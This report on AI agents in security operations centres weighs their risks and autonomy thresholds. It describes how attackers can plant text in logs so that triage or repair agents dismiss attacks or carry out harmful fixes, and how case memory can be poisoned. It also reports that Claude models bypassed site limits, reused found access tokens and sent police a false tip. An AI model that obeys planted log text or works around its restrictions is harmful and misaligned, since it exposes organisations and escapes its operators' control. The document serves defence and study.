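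Layered defences still let 8.4% of these attacks succeed. At that rate, an attacker who made eight independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

Some injected text never reaches the model. According to the Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, many log assistants give the model only the stored excerpts most relevant to the analyst's question. A centre can test which of its own fields reach the model. In *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour describes doing this with a production SIEM and the agents built on it.

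### Provoked containment

An attacker may also want the agent to act. For example, an intruder who wants to stop an administrator from intervening for an hour could repeatedly enter wrong passwords for the administrator's account. This could raise an alert, and an agent with permission to lock accounts might then lock the administrator out.

There doesn't seem to be a published test of how often attackers can get a security agent to lock out the wrong person. The closest evidence comes from Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, who attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Their attack has four steps:

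1. The attacker sends faulty requests to a public website, with text in the fields that the site is likely to log. The text gives a false cause for the errors and a harmful "fix".
2. The requests produce more than 100 errors in a minute, which raises an alert.
3. The alert starts the agent, which collects the logs and reads the text.
4. The agent recommends or carries out the fix, such as returning to an old software version with a known security hole.

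The false-diagnosis attack worked in 90% of 180 trials, which covered three applications, two agent designs and two models. The success rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1, the newer model. On the setup that was easiest to attack, ten standard injection phrases failed every time, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in more than half of the trials. A false diagnosis fits the agent's task, so it creates no obvious conflict for the agent to notice. Some agents even added true details, such as the exact version of the web server, that would make the diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

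Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to transfer to security agents. It probably would, because a triage agent also starts when an alert fires, and attackers can choose which alerts to set off. The 90% success rate may not transfer, since a security agent has more reason to distrust what it reads.

Automatic containment can disrupt innocent people even when nobody deliberately triggers it. In Canale's simulation, 2 of the 16 automatic actions each day affected harmless activity that resembled an attack. An attacker who knows what such activity looks like could presumably raise that number.

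### Imitating old false alarms

An attacker can mislead an agent by making an attack look like activity the centre usually dismisses. This doesn't require writing any text for the agent to read. If the sales team's VPN exits in Singapore and the centre has closed past alerts for that reason, the agent is more likely to dismiss an intruder's login from Singapore. Outsiders can't normally read the case history, but they can guess what the centre dismisses because many companies have the same false alarms, and published detection rules list them.

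Attackers could also skew a rule's case history. Suppose a rule has ten closed cases from the past month, six of them false positives. An attacker triggers it 40 more times with harmless activity, and analysts correctly close all 40 as false positives, so an audit of those closures would find no mistakes. The false-positive share rises from 60% to 92% just before the real attack.

Wrong closures are worse, because an agent that learns from past cases can repeat them. Suppose an intruder triggers one alert a week for five weeks, and the centre has a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing each. If the decisions are independent, the chance of dismissing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if the first wrong closure raises the chance of dismissing each later alert to 80%, the chance of dismissing all five is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%.

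Elastic's system looks back 30 days, which limits how long a single mistake lasts, but each new wrong closure starts another 30 days. The agent that studies past cases also reads their comments, which include earlier AI summaries. If an attacker's cover story gets into a summary, the agent may read it as part of the centre's own records when it works on the next case.

Companies already try to plant text in the memory of consumer AI assistants. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* reports that Microsoft found 31 companies doing this through "Summarize with AI" buttons in February 2026. No one seems to have measured an attack on a SOC's case memory.

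*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a related case, in which an attacker fakes reports about which software libraries work so that a coding agent recommends a malicious one. The paper suggests checking whether a single source contributes a disproportionate share of the records. In the example above, a single source behind 40 of the 50 closures would stand out.

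A centre could also limit when a past closure counts as a precedent. A closure that depended on the login coming from the company VPN should count only when the new login comes from that VPN, not whenever the rule fires. After confirming an incident, the centre should correct every earlier closure involving the same intruder, or the agent will keep learning from them.

### Floods of alerts

Attackers can flood the agent with alerts to use up its budget or the analysts' time. AIDA, the design described earlier, costs about 11 cents per alert, so 100,000 extra alerts in a day would cost around $11,000. If it wrongly escalated 1.2% of them, as it did in its benchmark, analysts would get about 1,200 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, these would take 300 hours to review, and the alert for the real attack would be in the same queue.

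A thousand copies of the same password-guessing alert are easy to group, so the attacker would have to vary them. Seymour also writes that injected text could cause decoy investigations and "denial of analysis", where the attacker stops the agent from reaching any conclusion. These could waste an agent's time without a flood of alerts.

Canale's results show that a high volume of harmless activity can hide attacks even when nobody intends it. To keep routine noise away from analysts, the recommended detection system gives less weight to rules that fire often. It divides a signal's score by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is the number of times the rule fires each day, so at 300 firings the signal has 1/31 of its full weight. But when harmless installations brought 300 new programs a day, rarity-weighted detection caught only 5% of attacks by new malicious programs, down from 70%.

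Anyone can easily set off a web-scanning rule, whereas installing 300 programs would be hard for an outsider. In Canale's test, a malware classifier that examined the program files caught 95% of those attacks, because the number of other installations doesn't change its score. Detection that relies on rarity also needs a check like this.

A centre also has to decide what to do when it can't keep up. Canale compared three policies for overloaded detectors. Queueing every event lost none of them but delayed detection by hours, while dropping events at random missed attacks in proportion to the share dropped. Dropping only the least useful logs, 14% of all events, did no measurable harm. For a triage agent, the most important rule is that it should never close an alert because it has run out of budget.

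### Attacks outside the laboratory

There doesn't appear to be a confirmed public case of criminals using log text to make a SOC's agent dismiss an attack. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful attempt would look like any other dismissed alert, and centres seldom reopen those.

In a test on live systems called AgentJacking, researchers sent fake error reports to Sentry, a service that developers use to track faults, containing a hidden instruction to run a software package. Agents at more than 100 organisations responded, according to @IT's *「エラーログをAIに解析させる」だけで感染 社内のAIを乗っ取る攻撃、対策は？*, which draws on an analysis by the security company Kaspersky. The package only contacted the researchers' server. Sentry blocked one specific pattern but did not attempt a full fix. These agents could install and run software, which a triage agent usually has no reason to do.

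Ordinary software flaws can give attackers more space for misleading text. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, found that the AI assistant OpenClaw copied parts of incoming connection requests into its logs without cleaning them. An outsider could insert nearly 15 kilobytes of text this way, enough for a false explanation several pages long.

Criminals have used legitimate agents against their owners. @IT describes an attack from August 2025 in which malicious versions of Nx, a software package for developers, looked for AI coding tools on victims' machines and prompted them to search for passwords and keys. Thousands of secrets leaked from hundreds of organisations. However, the malware started those agents itself, so it didn't need to hide instructions in a log.

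Injected text is also spreading on the web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google saw malicious examples rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by July the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, describes criminals building tools for such attacks. Attackers seem likely to try them against SOC agents too, if they haven't already.

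### Filters, better models and masking

Commercial filters for injected text do badly on logs. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) put 32 malicious texts into realistic cloud logs and error reports. Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside the log format. Pasquini and colleagues also got past filters from Microsoft and Meta.

The choice of model matters much more. Shah gave eight models access to commands for investigating and repairing cloud systems, and ran each model 160 times. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But Shah used fixed texts, and Canale's results suggest that an attacker who adapts the text would do better.

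The injections also had some influence on Sonnet, despite its result of zero. It ran other risky commands of its own choosing in 31 of the 160 trials, but in none of the 50 trials with harmless logs. It noticed the injection in 115 trials, so noticing hostile text evidently doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

Pasquini and colleagues protected their IT agents with masking, which finds the log fields that outsiders can write to and replaces the contents with labels such as "user 12". It stopped every attack in their tests. The same text always gets the same label, so an agent can still detect that one user name failed hundreds of times. Masking works well for IT faults because the text that outsiders write seldom matters to the repair.

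In security work, though, text written by an attacker is often the evidence. An agent can't judge a phishing email without its wording or recognise many web attacks without the request. A centre could mask browser names and typed user names for the Singapore login and lose little, but email would need another approach. A separate model could read the raw text and answer only fixed questions about it, such as whether the email asks for a password. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer, but couldn't pass a cover story on to the next agent.

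### Elastic's agent without tools

Pattern Finder, the agent in Elastic's pipeline that studies past cases, has no tools and makes no outside queries. Elastic says this makes it faster and "ensures that the behavior cannot be overridden by injected content".

That claim is too strong. Pattern Finder has no tools, so an attacker can't make it run a planted command or search for more data. But its behaviour also includes the conclusions it writes, which it bases on the current event and old case comments. The model in Pandey and Bhujang's test had no tools either, and it still accepted false authority in 68% of cases.

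Pattern Finder's output then goes to the investigation agent, which does have tools, and to the agent that writes the summaries. Some of that output is fairly safe to pass on. For example, Pattern Finder must call the activity "RARE" or "COMMON" and cannot recommend a severity below medium. But it also writes free-text notes on patterns and an explanation of its severity rating, and a cover story could reach the other agents through either.

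The investigation agent provides a partial check because it runs its own searches and must report whether the alert fits Pattern Finder's analysis. The pipeline's listed actions are mostly case comments and messages, so the most likely harm is a wrong verdict rather than a locked account. Elastic doesn't report testing the pipeline with injected text. It could reduce the risk with little effort by having ordinary code count the past false positives and passing on only the fixed-choice answers.

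### Permissions and independent checks

Separating an agent's ability to read data from its ability to act protects systems more than it protects the accuracy of the agent's verdicts. When Shah told the models to report their findings and not carry out fixes, most stopped running planted commands, but Llama still ran them in 30% of trials. Removing the tools is safer than asking a model not to use them. Narrow permissions also limit the harm attackers can do by provoking an agent into containment actions, since an agent that can't lock an administrator's account can't be tricked into locking it. These measures don't stop an agent from dismissing a real attack, because an agent needs permission to dismiss alerts to be useful for triage.

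The agent should base its verdicts on evidence that the attacker can't write. If a command line cites a repair ticket, the agent should look up the ticket and check that it covers this machine, this person and this time. An intruder who has taken over an employee's account may also control that person's calendar and chat messages, so for the Singapore login, a booking in the company's travel system or a phone call would be better evidence. A centre could enforce this with code that keeps an alert open if its only innocent explanation comes from fields the attacker could have written.

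Results from Canale's full pipeline, where one attack usually raises several alerts, give some support to this approach. The adaptive attacker tried to mislead Gemini 4 in seven attacks whose outcome depended on the model. It got the model to close the targeted alert twice, but both attacks had another alert that the attacker couldn't influence, so analysts would still have seen all seven. With only seven attempts, the true rate of hiding an attack from analysts could be as high as 35%. A centre can get a better estimate for its own agent by running some of its seeded attacks with and without cover stories and comparing the results.

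## Which actions can an agent safely take without approval?

Read-only access prevents an agent from locking out the wrong person, but also from stopping an intruder at night when no analyst is awake. Centres therefore have to choose which actions to allow without approval. It is easier to decide this for each action than for the agent as a whole, because the harm from a mistake can range from a few lost minutes to a lost database.

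| Action | Harm if the agent is wrong | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a note to a case | Analysts or other agents may rely on a false statement | Correct the note, once someone spots the error |
| Closing an alert | A real attack continues | Reopen the alert, though nobody has a reason to |
| Locking an account | One person can't work | Unlock it, which takes minutes once that person reaches the right colleague |
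| Isolating a laptop | One person loses the network, and often the usual ways to ask for help | Reconnect it, with the same delay |
| Isolating a production server | Customers or whole departments lose a service | Reconnect it, but the lost orders stay lost |
| Deleting data | The organisation loses records or evidence | Restore a backup, if there is one |

The table orders actions by how much disruption people would notice, which is misleading for the second row. Closing an alert ends the investigation, though it can look administrative because it disrupts nobody. Nobody complains when an alert is wrongly closed, whereas an employee who can't log in complains within minutes.

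How sure an agent should be before it closes an alert without review depends on the costs of a review and of a missed attack. As a rough example, if an analyst costs $60 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $15. If a missed attack would cost $20,000, skipping the review is cheaper only when the chance of an attack is below 15/20,000, or 0.075%. In the earlier example of a centre with 10 attack alerts among 10,000, the average alert has a 0.1% chance of being an attack. That is above the limit, so the agent needs some evidence that even an average alert is harmless. If the missed attack would cost $1 million, the limit falls to 0.0015%, or about one in 67,000. The example agent with 90% recall misses one attack in every 9,500 dismissals, so its closures would meet the first limit but not the second. No centre can review every alert, but it could bar the agent from closing those about its most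 valuable systems.

### When acting is cheaper than waiting

For containment, the agent has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the alert comes from a real attack, *L* the loss that acting now would avoid, and *D* the cost of the disruption if the activity is harmless. Waiting costs *p·L* on average and acting costs (1 − *p*)·*D*, so the agent should act when

*p·L* > (1 − *p*)·*D*

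Adding *p·D* to both sides gives *p*(*L* + *D*) > *D*, and therefore

*p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*)

The threshold can vary widely between actions, as two examples with invented figures show. Suppose that wrongly locking the Manchester employee's account costs $200 in lost work and helpdesk time, and that a prompt lock saves $20,000 if the Singapore login is an attack. The threshold is 200/20,200, or about 1%. For a payment server, suppose that a wrong disconnection costs $500,000 and a right one saves $1,000,000. The threshold is then 500,000/1,500,000, or about 33%. The agent should therefore lock the account even at a 5% chance of attack, but leave the server connected at a 30% chance.

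*L* is the hardest figure to estimate because it depends on what would happen without the agent. If an analyst could approve the lock within five minutes, and the intruder has only a 5% chance of doing the $20,000 of damage in that time, acting immediately saves $1,000 on average and the threshold rises to 17%. *L* should also exclude any disruption that a real attack would make necessary anyway. If the $1,000,000 for the payment server doesn't account for the $500,000 cost of taking it offline, *L* is $500,000 and the threshold is 50%.

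The formula also implies that an agent should almost never delete anything. Deleting a malicious file achieves little more than quarantining it, so *L* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%.

A milder action is often worth taking at a much lower chance of attack. The agent could end the Singapore session and require a fresh login, which might cost an innocent employee $10 of time. If that avoided half of the $20,000 loss, it would be worth doing at a 0.1% chance of attack. Bugal, the Sophos executive whom PCQuest interviewed, describes similar precautions that can begin before an investigation ends, such as stopping a suspicious process from moving between systems or a user from opening more sessions.

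### Confidence that matches reality

The formula only works if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the alerts it rates at 30% turn out to be attacks. A language model's stated confidence may be far from calibrated. AIDA's Strategist, for example, was 95% confident that a harmless series of mail logins was an attack.

Overconfidence does little harm when the threshold is low. If the agent puts the chance of attack at 20% and the true figure is 5%, locking the account is still correct. But if it puts the chance of an attack on the payment server at 60% and the true figure is 10%, disconnecting the server costs $450,000 on average to save $100,000. A centre can check calibration by grouping past alerts by stated confidence and counting the attacks in each group. This works for account alerts, which are common, but a centre that gets three serious server alerts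 a year will never have enough of them to check calibration this way, even though overconfidence does more harm there.

A low threshold can also fail when it leads to many lockouts at once. At AIDA's benchmark error rates, the example centre would get 127 escalations a day, about 8% of them real. If all of them concerned accounts, locking all 127 would be justified under the formula, because it would cost about $23,000 in disruption and save about $194,000. But locking out 117 innocent people a day would overload the helpdesk, so each would wait longer and *D* would rise above $200.

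Microsoft sets a much higher standard for automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender security software that contains accounts and devices without human approval. It uses purpose-built detectors, including some small language models, rather than a general agent. Microsoft requires at least 99% of their detections to be real attacks, tests new detectors in an audit mode first, and releases them gradually.

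Microsoft's 99% is an average over many incidents. As a threshold for a single alert, it would make sense only if a wrong action cost 99 times as much as the attack. Microsoft does have good reasons for caution, since it doesn't know what downtime costs each customer and one faulty detector could affect thousands of them. In Canale's simulation, described earlier, 14 of the 16 automatic actions a day (88%) hit real attacks, which would meet both thresholds in the example but not Microsoft's. The 99% figure doesn't measure how many attacks Defender leaves for people to contain.

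### What a delay costs

Attackers' speed is the main argument for letting agents act without approval. It is usually measured by breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and their move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout in criminal attacks took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) gives earlier averages of 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that the security company ReliaQuest found an average of 34 minutes among its customers, and that the fastest data theft it recorded took six minutes.

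Attackers now use agents too. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attacker's agent that CrowdStrike found in the network of an Argentine healthcare organisation. When access controls blocked its first attempt, it switched to another method within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later it had extracted five password hashes (scrambled passwords that attackers can try to crack) from the server that manages the organisation's accounts. Blocking a single step may gain a defender very little time. CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure.

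All of these companies sell faster response. So does Sophos, yet *Nowhere, man* (2026), its yearly report on attackers, finds that the hype about AI "didn’t deliver a sea change for practical defense". The breakout figures also start from the first access, while many alerts fire much later. If an intruder has already been inside for two weeks, another five minutes for approval probably changes little.

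The figures also don't separate the time spent waiting for approval from the rest of the work. ReliaQuest says its customers contain attacks in four minutes on average with agents and 16 hours without automation. Most of those 16 hours are presumably spent on alerts waiting in a queue and on the investigation, rather than on waiting for approval.

Microsoft gives a more detailed timeline for one attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. A malicious program ran on an employee's machine, and two detectors flagged it at 09:23:20. After 102 seconds, Defender decided to isolate the machine, which took another 26 seconds. Microsoft suggests that waiting for human approval could have let the attacker steal passwords. That is possible, but approval within a minute would have extended the total response time only from about two minutes to about three.

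On this evidence, automating the investigation saves far more time than removing the approval step, as long as someone is available to approve. At night or on a public holiday, approval could take hours. *L* is then much larger, so a centre could reasonably give its agent more authority outside working hours.

### What practitioners want, and what they allow

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners, who disagreed about automated response. One in-house analyst thought delay was more dangerous than a mistaken action, because if an agent wrongly locks an account, "the admin can unlock it the next day". An analyst at a managed provider thought automated actions were too risky and doubted they were feasible. A SOC manager worried that an agent might block a legitimate partner's domain or isolate a critical server.

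Specifying the action resolves some of this disagreement. The first analyst was talking about an account and the manager about a server, and the formula supports both positions. But "the next day" is a long time for a nurse or a trader to be locked out. If a wrong lock costs $2,000 instead of $200, the threshold rises from 1% to 9%.

The same manager described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like it. These false alerts were a nuisance, but an agent with permission to isolate machines might have cut off the backup server every night, leaving the company without recent backups to restore from after a ransomware attack.

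Most of the practitioners wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This is sensible for escalation, where a false alarm takes 15 minutes of an analyst's time, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to containment, where the loss from a false alarm is *D*. An agent that does both needs a low threshold for escalating an alert and a separate, usually higher, threshold for acting on it.

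Most security operations centres limit what agents can do without approval. In Strike48's survey of 534 security and IT leaders, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, 30% let their agents act with high or full autonomy and 23% let them act within defined boundaries. The other 47% have people carry out the actions or approve them in advance. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* cites a 2026 survey of 250 leaders and practitioners in which 57% of teams using AI require a person to review every verdict, and only 30% let it carry out even low-risk actions automatically. "High autonomy" in the first survey may therefore often mean closing alerts rather than locking accounts.

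In May, 84% of leaders surveyed by Strike48 agreed that agents should handle tier 1 work, but only 22% were ready to fully automate even its most basic tasks. More than half (57%) worried that an agent might act on incomplete data. Strike48 has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells access to more complete log data, but the worry is reasonable given how often agents in ALERT-BENCH misread empty searches.

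The later survey also asked what teams would require before trusting an agent to act alone. The top five answers were:

- a long enough record of accurate decisions on the team's own alerts (57%)
- a complete log of what the agent did and which data it relied on (53%)
- limits that software enforces, so that the agent can't simply ignore them (46%)
- an exact definition of each agent's scope (44%)
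- a dependable way to reverse whatever the agent does (40%)

With proven accuracy, a team knows how far to trust *p*. A reliable undo lowers *D*, and enforced limits and a narrow scope cap it. Undo came last of the five, though it is by far the easiest to test, since a centre can lock a dummy account and time the restoration. Proving accuracy could take hundreds of seeded attacks.

### Approval and veto

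With prior approval, the agent investigates and prepares an action, and a person authorises it before it is carried out. At the managed provider Foresite, a named analyst reviews each investigation before any response. Foresite also advertises automated response in under 15 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read an investigation, so either the 15 seconds are counted from the approval or some minor actions don't need approval.

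With a veto, the agent goes ahead unless a person stops it. It might announce that it will isolate a laptop in five minutes, or it might isolate the laptop immediately and tell an analyst, who can reverse the decision. Bugal recommends direct approval for some decisions and supervision for others, and says people should be able to interrupt any action that could affect essential systems or disrupt users.

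The two designs differ most when nobody answers, because an agent that needs approval waits while the attacker carries on, and an agent subject to a veto acts. A veto therefore suits account locks and actions on laptops, where a mistake does little harm and a delay may do more. Approval is better for the payment server, unless its owner has agreed in advance to specific exceptions, such as disconnecting it if ransomware has started to encrypt files. A five-minute countdown before the action gives an analyst time to object, but it also gives an intruder five more minutes. Both designs assume that the person checks the agent's work, which is far from certain.

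Some vendors let customers decide which actions an agent can take without approval. In Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike touts agentic SOC to tackle security woes*, CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, calls the company's version "bounded autonomy" and says customers define when and how automated actions occur. That flexibility is useful, but customers have to work out *L* and *D* themselves.

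### Rollback, and what it can't restore

Microsoft lets security staff undo every automatic action and lists these actions in its Action center. Isolation is also time-limited, so a machine reconnects even if staff forget about it. Full automatic isolation covers only employees' workstations. It excludes servers, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, although Microsoft Defender can still contain them in more limited ways. In TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, a Microsoft manager explained this caution by saying that stopping ransomware wins praise, but isolating machines by mistake would seriously disrupt the business.

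Staff can undo a mistaken action quickly only if they find out about it quickly. trackr.live gives the example of a user who can't reach anyone for 90 minutes after a mistaken isolation. An employee whose laptop is offline can't use it to send a Slack message, so a centre that isolates laptops automatically needs a phone number that employees know and someone to answer it.

Rollback is much harder when many machines need it at once, as mistakes by older automated security tools show. In 2017, the antivirus company Webroot issued a faulty rule that classed Windows system files as malware and quarantined them. Webroot said the rule was live for 13 minutes, according to iTnews' *Webroot bricks Windows PCs after flagging system files as malware*, but PCWorld's *Webroot deletes Windows files and causes serious problems for users* reports two hours.

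The repair took far longer, because customers had to override the decision for each file by hand, and their machines could then take up to 24 hours to pick up the change. One managed provider had more than 3,000 client sites to fix, and another found most of its backup servers were affected too. Webroot warned customers not to empty the quarantine, because that would have made the files unrecoverable.

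Two more recent cases involved Microsoft. In April 2025, it discovered that it had been storing some of the tokens that keep users signed in, instead of only details about them. Those tokens were then accidentally invalidated, which set off false alerts about leaked passwords and locked users out at many organisations over about five hours, according to SOCRadar. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that administrators suspected a false alarm because the affected accounts had passwords not used elsewhere. In 2026, Defender quarantined two root certificates, which Windows uses to verify websites and software. A later update restored them, according to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups*.

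None of these tools was a language-model agent, and there doesn't seem to be a public case of a SOC agent doing comparable damage. But an agent could fail in the same way. The threshold formula treats each alert separately, while a bad rule or prompt produces the same mistake everywhere. If an agent wrongly locked 5,000 accounts at $200 each, it would cost $1 million.

A cap on the number of actions is a simple protection. If the agent needs approval after locking ten accounts in an hour, the same fault costs $2,000 before a person looks at it. The cap also limits the damage when attackers deliberately trigger lockouts. Stopping a real attack might require more than ten lockouts, but an analyst should be involved in an attack that large anyway.

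### Enforced limits

An instruction such as "never lock an administrator's account" works only if the model follows it. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most cases involved a model working around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. In September, while investigating Claude's break-ins during security tests, Anthropic had found a more serious form of this behaviour, which it called "recklessness".

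Several of the October cases have close parallels in a SOC:

- Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file and used them to query a local government's map server directly. Security agents read logs and configuration files all day, and some of these contain tokens.
- Several models used link shorteners to get around a limit on the length of web addresses. Anthropic had set that limit partly to block injection attacks, so the models bypassed a technical control, not just an instruction.
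- Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. It seems to have misunderstood the website rather than ignored the instruction.
- The same model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later.

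Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often a SOC agent would do something similar. The last case shows a weakness of relying on vetoes, because people can't stop an action they haven't noticed.

A limit is firmer if the system that carries out the action enforces it. The agent could send each lock request to a small program that refuses to lock administrators' accounts, counts the locks in the past hour and sets an expiry time. The agent's own credentials should not let it lock anything directly. If the agent also has a command line with administrator rights, it can go around the program, as the models did with the link shorteners.

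Anthropic has also added a classifier to its own tests that checks for attempts to escape the test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic also tried its newer detection and blocking tools on the cases it disclosed in October, and they stopped all of them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Stopping them is a minimum standard, since Anthropic already knew about those cases and the next workaround may look different.

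A centre can test the limits it sets on an agent before relying on them. In a copy of its systems, it could give the agent a task that seems to require locking a protected account, leave a working administrator token in one of the logs, and then check whether the agent locked the account.

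## Do human reviewers catch the agent's mistakes?

Approvals, vetoes and the common rule that a person must review every verdict protect a centre only if people notice when the agent is wrong. How much the review rule helps depends on which verdicts people read and how often they spot a mistake.

In the earlier example of a centre with 10,000 alerts a day, the agent escalates about 509 alerts, including 9 of the day's 10 attacks, and dismisses the rest. Analysts who review only the escalations can filter out false alarms, but they can't catch the tenth attack because they never see it. They may also miss some of the other nine by wrongly overruling the agent.

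Reviewing 10,000 dismissed alerts at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours, or more than ten full shifts. Thirty seconds is enough to read the agent's summary but not to repeat its searches. If the agent searched the VPN logs for the wrong user name and found nothing, the reviewer will read that there was no suspicious activity, just as they would for a harmless alert.

If the agent misses 10% of attacks and reviewers catch half of those misses, 5% of attacks still get through. If reviewers catch only one miss in ten, 9% get through, and the example centre spends about 80 hours a day to find one extra attack every ten days. The value of review therefore depends on the reviewers' catch rate, which very few studies have measured.

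### Over-reliance

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting an automated system's output without the checking it needs. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) describe the two kinds of error it produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by isolating a healthy laptop because the agent called it infected. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem the system didn't flag, such as an intruder's mail rule that the agent's report leaves out. An agent that wrongly dismisses an alert makes both errors more likely, because the analyst accepts the verdict and has no prompt to look for what is missing.

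According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have found errors among people using older automated systems in aviation and monitoring, and automation bias in medical diagnosis with AI. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much, may be smaller among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker evidence or none. Results from online workers are therefore a poor guide to the behaviour of security analysts, who are also experts.

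### What 25 practitioners fear

Analysts and their managers take over-reliance seriously. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers (who attack their own organisation to test its defences). All had used language models. In interviews averaging 79 minutes, each participant sketched an ideal workflow with a language model, argued against it, and rated five risks.

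Over-reliance got the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." SOC staff in older studies complained mostly about false alarms, but these participants worried more about attacks that an analyst might let through by trusting the model.

Participants blamed people more than the technology. They mentioned inexperience, habit, time pressure, exhaustion, fluent but wrong explanations, and a weaker sense of responsibility when the decision is shared with a machine. A SOC manager expected staff to skip one review because the tool had been working well, then gradually skip more, until the model was making decisions that nobody had chosen to give it.

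A few participants said they don't always check a model's output. The true number could be higher, because people are reluctant to admit this to a researcher. The interviews cover what practitioners believe and expect, so they can't show how often over-reliance has let an attack through.

### An experiment with deliberately wrong verdicts

Only one published experiment seems to have deliberately given professional security analysts wrong AI verdicts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an agent made by Microsoft, his employer. He recruited 167 outside analysts to each judge 25 emails that Microsoft staff had reported as suspicious. The analysts earned more for speed and accuracy.

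A control group of 52 analysts worked without AI, and another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. The remaining 59 got the emails in the order the agent had sorted them, but didn't know that AI was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by labelling real phishing emails "not malicious", with a plausible explanation borrowed from a harmless email, and doing the reverse for some harmless ones. Each analyst got one email of each kind.

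| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong without AI | Analysts wrong with the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Harmless (wrong) | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless | Phishing (wrong) | 48% | 54% |
| Phishing | Phishing (right) | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Harmless (right) | 35% | 14% |

The wrong "harmless" verdict raised the share of analysts who missed the attack from 9 of 52 to 26 of 56. Because the groups were small, the true increase could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

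The wrong "phishing" verdict had no statistically significant effect, and Bono concludes that analysts were not accepting the agent's phishing verdicts without checking them. That is plausible, since they also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. But the data are compatible with an increase of up to 24 points in wrong answers, so the trial can't rule out over-reliance on false alarms.

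Two features of the trial could have exaggerated the 46%. Bono told the analysts that "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, which made it reasonable to accept them. The wrongly dismissed email also appeared among 19 harmless ones late in the queue, whereas the control group got its emails in random order. Comparison with a third group, which had the same order but no verdicts, could separate the two effects, but Bono doesn't report that group's error rate on these emails.

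Real reviewers might also do worse because attacks are much rarer among the dismissals they check, and people who almost never find anything probably look less carefully. One in 20 of the dismissed emails was an attack, compared with one in 9,500 dismissals at the example centre.

### Is it worth reviewing dismissals?

Bono says human reviewers don't catch the agent's mistakes, because analysts mostly agree with its dismissals. Microsoft's product already closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to analysts.

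His numbers only partly support this. The trial's design assumed that the agent catches 80% of phishing emails. At that rate, if analysts see only the emails it flags and confirm 88% of the real attacks among them, they catch 70% of all phishing. If they also read the emails it dismisses and catch 54% of the attacks there, the total rises substantially, to 81%.

Analysts also raised false alarms, reopening 14% of the correctly dismissed emails. At the same rates, reviewers at the example centre would reopen about 1,330 harmless alerts a day and recover one missed attack every two days, which is an unworkable load for any centre. Full review makes more sense for a short queue where attacks are common, such as reported emails, about 12% of which were malicious in Bono's original sample.

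### Studies of analysts at work with AI

Most other studies test whether AI makes analysts better, without planting any mistakes. The best-known numbers come from *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without Dropzone AI's agent on two simulated alerts, one about access to an Amazon storage bucket and one about failed Microsoft logins.

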